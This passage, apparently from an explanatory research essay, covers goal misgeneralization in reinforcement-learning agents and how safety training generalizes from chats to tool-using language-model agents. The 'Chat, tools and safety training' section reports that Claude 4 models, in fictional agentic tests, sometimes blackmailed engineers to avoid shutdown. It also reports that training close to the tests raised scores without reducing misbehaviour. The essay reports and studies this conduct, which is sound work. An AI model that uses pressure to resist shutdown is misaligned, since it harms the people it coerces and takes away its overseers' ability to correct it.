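That figure comes from scores fitted to each agent's own choices. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts preferences from the training history alone, using one set of 57 parameters for all agents. On the data used to fit it, this model identified the preferred object 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% by a measure that ignores runs in which the agent reached neither object.

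The model gives each feature, such as "red" or "cross", a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its features' weights. Training on a goal adjusts the weights until the goal's value reaches a fixed level $v$. If all features are equally easy to learn and the network does not confuse them, the adjustment is

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{v-\phi\cdot w}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature. The next table applies this formula with $v=1$ and all weights starting at zero.

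| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both goals at once | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

This simplified calculation reproduces the main patterns in the experiments. An agent that trained first on the red diamond still values diamonds after the second stage. Red, which both goals share, becomes stronger. Because red already accounts for much of the second goal's value, the agent learns to value crosses less than it otherwise would. Reversing the order of the goals changes the result only if they share a feature. In the real agents, shape generally mattered more than colour, and the cross was the strongest feature.

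IRM and V-REx treat the environments as an unordered set, so their objectives are the same whether the diamonds came first or last. But order had only a small effect in these experiments. On Brown and Young's measure of prediction error, their full model scored 0.151, a version that left out the order of the stages scored 0.153, and one that left out the first stage scored 0.204. Random guessing scored 0.368. It is therefore more important for a designer to know what the earlier goals were than to know the order in which the agent learned them.

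The value of diamonds persists because the second-stage mazes contain none, so valuing them does not reduce the agent's reward. The model's equations imply that putting unrewarded diamonds in those mazes would lower the value of diamonds, provided the agent sometimes goes to them. The experiments used one kind of network, one random seed per agent and at most two stages, so results may differ for longer training histories.

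### Chat, tools and safety training

Language models can also encounter a new environment when developers train them mainly in conversations and then deploy them as agents with tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a case at Anthropic. Nearly all the harmlessness training environments for its Claude 4 models were chats without tools. In fictional scenarios where the models acted on their own, they sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers mainly blame gaps in the safety training, which left the models to fall back on patterns from their original training text. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that models which comply fully in text-only settings may turn to high-risk behaviour once they have tools.

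Kutasov and colleagues then added tool definitions to the training chats and made the system prompts (the standing instructions to the model) more varied. The tools did not help with the users' requests, but training on these chats substantially reduced misbehaviour in the agentic tests. This resembles placing some coins at random, because safe behaviour had always occurred in the absence of tools and the new data broke that link.

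Training on about 30 million tokens of examples in which the model behaved well in scenarios similar to the tests reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens to about 1%. But training on only 3 million tokens of chats in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice produced the same improvement. It also produced the best results on a broader set of automated tests.

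The advice data succeeded without resembling the test environment, so training data doesn't have to cover every kind of environment to improve behaviour in new ones. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which a model rewrote the answers to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the character and values it intends for the model. Anthropic also reports that single-turn conversations can improve behaviour in complex agentic settings after a preparatory stage called model spec midtraining. However, all of these results come from tests that a model might recognize as tests.

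*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that four models trained for safety kept 84% of their safety gains after they were then trained for helpfulness. Brown and Young's results would lead us to expect some persistence, although the mechanism may be different.

Agents may need more varied training to behave safely than to behave competently. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents included a controller for a simulated quadcopter and a language model that handled customer-management tasks. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

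Slutzky and colleagues also prove, for a simple class of control problems, that the best safe policy can change more sharply from one task to the next than the best policy without safety requirements. If it changes twice as sharply, training tasks may have to be twice as close together to keep errors equally small. For tasks that vary in ten independent ways, that could require about a thousand times as many training tasks. This is a worst-case estimate, but it suggests that an agent may need more environments to learn to use a skill safely than to learn the skill itself.

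### Whether scale removes causal confusion

The argument that causal confusion will fade with scale rests on more than better compression. Large models also train on far more varied data than any CoinRun agent, and they can learn about causes from text, as people learn science from books without running experiments. If a model is still confused when it starts to act, further training on the results of its actions may correct it.

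The main objection is that more data does not help a model identify a cause it cannot observe. Suppose one CoinRun generator puts the coin at the wall in 90% of levels and another does so in 60%, but the agent cannot see the coin. If ERM is trained on equal numbers of levels from both, it predicts a reward in 75% of runs that reach the wall. Adding more levels in the same proportions would not change this prediction. Adding an equal share of levels from a third generator, which puts the coin there in 10% of levels, would lower it to 53%, which is wrong for all three generators. Providing an environment label or making the coin visible would fix the predictions.

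Diverse data are much more useful if the model can observe the cause, as with the randomly placed coins. The number of examples matters less than which correlations they break. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that more diverse environments helped ERM about as much as IRM.

Training a model on the results of its own actions is a weaker safeguard, because those actions can put it in unfamiliar situations faster than developers can retrain it.

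### Choosing the environments

These results suggest randomizing suspected proxies separately from one another. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to find a yellow line placed in random positions. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Moving the line around had removed position as a proxy, but the target in training was still always both yellow and a line. A designer who wanted the agent to find lines would have needed to include red lines with a reward and yellow gems without one in training.

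Small independent variations in the proxies may not be enough to separate them from the real goal, because an agent can combine several proxies and so compensate for errors in any one. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and nine cues each indicate the right door in 90% of levels, with independent errors. A majority vote among the cues is wrong in fewer than one level in a thousand, so ordinary training barely favors the real goal over the vote. If all nine cues are instead random in the same tenth of levels, the vote is wrong in about 5% of levels overall. It is therefore better to randomize every suspected proxy completely in some levels than to disturb each one slightly in all of them.

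Developers should also record which environment each example came from, even if they use ordinary training. Lin and colleagues showed that invariant features cannot, in general, be identified from pooled data, so discarded environment labels may be impossible to recover. With the labels, developers can check the loss in each environment and give more weight to those where the agent does badly. It also makes sense to record the training stage and its goal, so that later environments can include earlier goals as unrewarded distractors.

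Finally, designers should hold out whole environments for testing, not just individual levels or examples. *EnvHarness* (2026) takes skills learned from all but one type of household task and tests them on the remaining type. Skills learned in deliberately altered environments scored 3.1 points higher on average than those learned in the original environments. But this average hides a wide range, from a gain of 16.4 points when cleaning tasks were held out to a loss of 8.7 points when heating tasks were held out.

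The suspected proxy and the intended goal have to conflict in some of the held-out environments, and the designer has to keep all of these environments out of training and tuning. The designer also needs a baseline for accidental success, like the 55.5% for always moving right in CoinRun. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to their agentic tests improved the test results without reducing misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which made the tests less useful for detecting problems. Anthropic later created new simulated deployments and found concerning behaviour in them, despite the progress developers had made on the original blackmail tests.
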